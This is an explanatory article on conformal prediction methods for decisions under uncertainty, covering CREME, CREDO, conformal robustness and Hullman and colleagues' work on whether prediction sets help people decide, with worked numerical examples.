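Zhou and Zhu propose CREME, a method for choosing the level of caution from data. The user lists several margins in advance and estimates two losses for each, whereas conformal risk control starts with a limit on the loss and finds a margin that meets it. The first loss is the miss rate, the share of outcomes that fall outside the set. The second is regret, here the profit the shop would have made by knowing demand in advance minus the profit it made. Each estimate is (total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1), the same quantity that conformal risk control keeps below its limit, where B is 1 for a miss and, for this shop, 2 for regret. The user plots the pairs of estimates and picks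 the preferred trade-off.

Suppose the shop has records of ten typical days. The true average regret is 0.95 at 95% coverage and 0.67 at 33% coverage, and the estimates would be about 1.05 and 0.79. For any fixed margin, the estimate averaged over calibration sets is at least as high as the true loss.

Adding B changes the estimate for every margin in the same way, so the shop would choose the same margin by comparing plain averages. The correction matters only when the shop compares an estimate with an outside figure, such as the most regret it will accept. Because of the optimizer's curse, the guarantee also doesn't cover a margin chosen for its low estimate.

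Zhou and Zhu add a further allowance for users who want 95% confidence in a single calibration. For the shop's regret, this allowance is 1.24 with ten days of data, which pushes the bound above 2, the largest possible regret. It falls to 0.32 with 100 days, still more than the 0.29 separating the two margins, and to 0.09 with 1,000 days.

Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four simulated problems: this shop, a linear program, an investment portfolio and a shortest-path problem. With ten calibration cases, three standard ways of setting a 95% margin produced few misses but high regret. CREME's choice came close to the best trade-off for the stated weights. When only misses counted, the standard methods also did well, as expected. Zhou and Zhu set B to the largest regret in 100 simulations, which a user with ten real cases could not do.

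### The price of one more point of reliability

Managers often know what cost they can accept but not what coverage they want. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, connect the two. In their second formulation, the manager names a target cost, and the method finds the decision with the lowest fragility, the most by which the cost can exceed the target per unit of forecast error. They prove that, when the uncertainty affects only the objective and certain convexity and duality conditions hold, choosing a target and choosing a coverage level lead to the same family of decisions. The price of extra coverage is then

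fragility ÷ density of forecast errors at the current margin

The density measures how many errors lie close to the margin. Where few do, the margin must grow a lot to cover one more percent of cases. Suppose forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 125 MPa and fragility is $10 per MPa. One more percentage point of coverage then costs about $61 at 90%, $107 at 95% and $432 at 99%. A manager can stop raising coverage when the next point costs more than it is worth. With little data, the density in the tail is the hardest part of this formula to estimate.

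In a knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a limited budget with the most valuable items, Zhao and colleagues' method achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more utility than two other robust methods. It nearly matched a method that simply trusts the forecast, so the gain came from avoiding the other robust methods' excess caution. Zhao and colleagues advise improving the forecast first. They also found that scaling the safety margin by a second model's estimate of the error can backfire if that model adds noise, which is likely with few examples. Their bound on the chance of missing a target by a given amount includes a term √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where n is the number of cases and ε is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With 50 cases and ε at 5%, the bound can't fall below 17%.

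Lowering the coverage level always means less caution under the max-min rule, but it can mean more under the rule from Wang and Dobriban, which penalizes losses outside the prediction set more heavily as α (one minus the coverage level) grows. In their X-ray task with the larger losses, doing nothing for a patient whose set contains only normal lungs scores 100α and further testing scores 6, so the patient gets a test only if α is above 6%. A hospital that lowered its coverage from 95% to 90% would therefore test more of these patients. With the original losses, the threshold is 60%, so the coverage level hardly matters.

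Their method for building sets to suit this rule, risk-optimal conformal prediction, also lets coverage vary between cases. They tested it on a simplified driving task in which an image detector judged whether there was a hazard ahead, to the left or to the right. The max-min rule's actual losses began to rise from an α of about 3%, while the risk-optimal method's losses stayed stable. The rule with the penalty did better than max-min from that level on when both used the same prediction sets.

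### Checking a decision that a person proposes

Experts often have a decision in mind and want to know how much to trust it. *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) presents CREDO, a method that estimates an upper bound on the chance that a proposed decision will not be the best one. Suppose a planner can upgrade one of two substations and proposes A, and the better choice is whichever gains more solar panels. CREDO would estimate an upper bound on the chance that B gains more.

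1. Find the outcomes for which the proposal would be best. Here, these are all the outcomes in which A gains more panels than B.
2. Train a generative model, which draws possible outcomes instead of giving one prediction, and draw many outcomes for the coming month.
3. Score each draw. A draw outside the region from step 1 scores zero. For a draw inside it, measure the distance to the region's edge, count the calibration errors smaller than that distance, and divide by n + 1.
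4. Average the scores and subtract the result from 1.

With eight calibration cases, a draw of 12 panels for A and 5 for B lies 4.9 from the edge of the region where A is the right choice. If six calibration errors are smaller than that, the draw scores 6/9. A draw of 10 and 4 might score 5/9, and a draw of 6 and 9 scores zero because it favors B. The three scores average 41%, so the bound on the chance that A is the wrong choice is 59%. Counting the draws that favor B would have given 33%. In simulations, estimates from counting draws were high enough only about half the time, while CREDO's always were. With n calibration cases, CREDO's bound can never fall below 1/(n + 1), which is 11% for eight cases.

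The guarantee holds on average, not for each decision. The theorem assumes only exchangeable data, but a bad enough generative model can break the guarantee. Suppose the true outcome is always −50 and the model draws −50 or +50 equally often, so half the calibration errors are 0 and half are 100. Take a proposal that is best only when the outcome is positive. Each draw of +50 is 50 from the edge of that range and scores about one half, while each draw of −50 scores zero, so the average is about one quarter. CREDO then estimates a 75% chance that the proposal is wrong, when the true chance is 100%. Milder faults may do no harm. When Zhou and colleagues gave a model the wrong weights for two clusters of outcomes, the estimates stayed conservative.

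Their real case is a utility in Indianapolis with records of more than 1,700 solar installations from 2010 to 2024. It had four substations to consider and money to upgrade two. Zhou and colleagues split each 24-month window into eight months for training, eight for calibration and eight for testing. CREDO's safest plan was to upgrade substations A and C. They then ranked each method's choice by how often that plan proved best in the test months, where 1 is the top rank:

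| Method | Average rank over 12 periods |
|---|---|
| CREDO | 1.75 |
| Optimising for the average forecast | 1.75 |
| Training the forecast on decision quality | 1.92 |
| A related method with a simpler training loss | 2.67 |
| Robust optimisation | 3.00 |

The standard errors range from 0.9 to 1.7, so twelve periods are too few to tell the methods apart. CREDO tied with the simplest method, though its advantage was clearer in simulations with several clusters of outcomes. Zhou and colleagues also had to assume the upgrade costs, penalties and capacity limits.

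A decision that is usually best can still be a bad choice. Approving the engineer's part would rank highest on CREDO's measure because it is the best action 97.1% of the time, but it loses $1,900 on average. An expert should therefore use the measure alongside an estimate of how much the proposal could lose.

### When to wait, ask or test

A decision maker with a poor bound can take a safe default, abstain, pass the case to a person or collect more data. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats abstaining to gather information as an action with its own cost. The value of information is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss of the best decision.

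The engineer's safe default is to reinforce the part. Breaking a ninth specimen has no value because no result could change that decision. Approval pays only if the estimated chance of a break is below 1%, and the most favourable result, a strength of about 1046 MPa, would lower it only from 2.9% to 2.0%. If the average and spread stayed the same, it would take 61 more specimens to bring the estimate below 1%. Even with unlimited tests, approval would then be worth only about $180 a part, so a large test programme pays only if it serves many parts.

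A test of the part itself is worth more. Suppose a scan lets 95% of sound parts pass and catches 90% of weak ones. If the engineer approves the parts that pass and reinforces the rest, the average value is

0.971 × 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.029 × 0.10 × $99,000 = $635

| Response | Average value per part |
|---|---|
| Approve without further checks | −$1,900 |
| Reinforce | $0 |
| Break a ninth specimen, then decide | $0 minus the price of the test |
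| Scan the part, and approve it if it passes | $635 minus the price of the scan |

The scan is worth buying at any price below $635. If it caught less than 68% of weak parts, it would be worth nothing, because the engineer would still do better to reinforce every part.

The same arithmetic applies to handing the part to an inspector, who helps only by noticing something the model has missed. Hullman and colleagues cite many studies in which people with no extra information made worse decisions on average than statistical models did. A doctor is more likely to improve on a model's reading of a scan if she can examine the patient than if she sees only the same scan.

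Abstaining is safe only if the default action is safe. Reinforcing a part costs nothing in this example, but a clinic that declines to diagnose a patient may leave a serious illness untreated. A system that abstains too often also fills specialists' time with routine cases.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Many of these methods end by showing a person a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues argue that its value to that person is unclear, because a set does not show which of its members is most likely. They take a case with three possible conditions, whose prior chances are 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. A model with 95% coverage returns the set {B, C}. Three readers could each reach a different conclusion:

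- One reader rescales the prior chances within the set and gives B 63%, C 32% and A 5%.
- Another treats the two as equally likely and gives each 50%.
- A third knows how often the model returns this set for each condition. If it does so for 2% of patients with A, 30% with B and 80% with C, Bayes' rule gives C 55%, B 41% and A 4%.

Only the third reader is right, and few people will have that information. A reader who wants the best worst-case result can still use the max-min rule, but one who wants the best average result needs calibrated probabilities.

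The argument for prediction sets is strongest when data are scarce. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate probabilities grow exponentially with the number of classes, whereas a conformal set keeps its average coverage at any calibration size. Probabilities can also mislead a person who has information the model lacks, because they are calibrated only for the model's inputs. A set may save effort too, by giving a doctor three diagnoses to consider instead of a thousand.

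Experiments have found benefits from prediction sets. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023) in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within the set. This rule answers part of the critique, because people no longer have to decide how far to trust the set. Its benefit depends on how accurate the person is alone. With 95% coverage, nobody who must choose from the set can be right more than 95% of the time, so an expert who is right 97% of the time alone would do worse. A person who is right 70% of the time alone gains if they choose correctly in at least 74% of the cases where the set contains the answer.

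People use prediction sets in different ways when they are free to choose. Hullman and colleagues report a study in which some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set before looking closely at the image. In interviews, some clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that made a treatment dangerous, and others said they would use them to decide who should stay in hospital.

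Accuracy also doesn't fully measure how much people are helped. A doctor who follows up a possible melanoma may be right even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does far more harm. An experiment that scores only correct labels would count that as a mistake. Some researchers choose the coverage level by testing which leads people to the best decisions. Hullman and colleagues warn against using that level in other settings, since a small change in the task or the group of experts can change which level works best.
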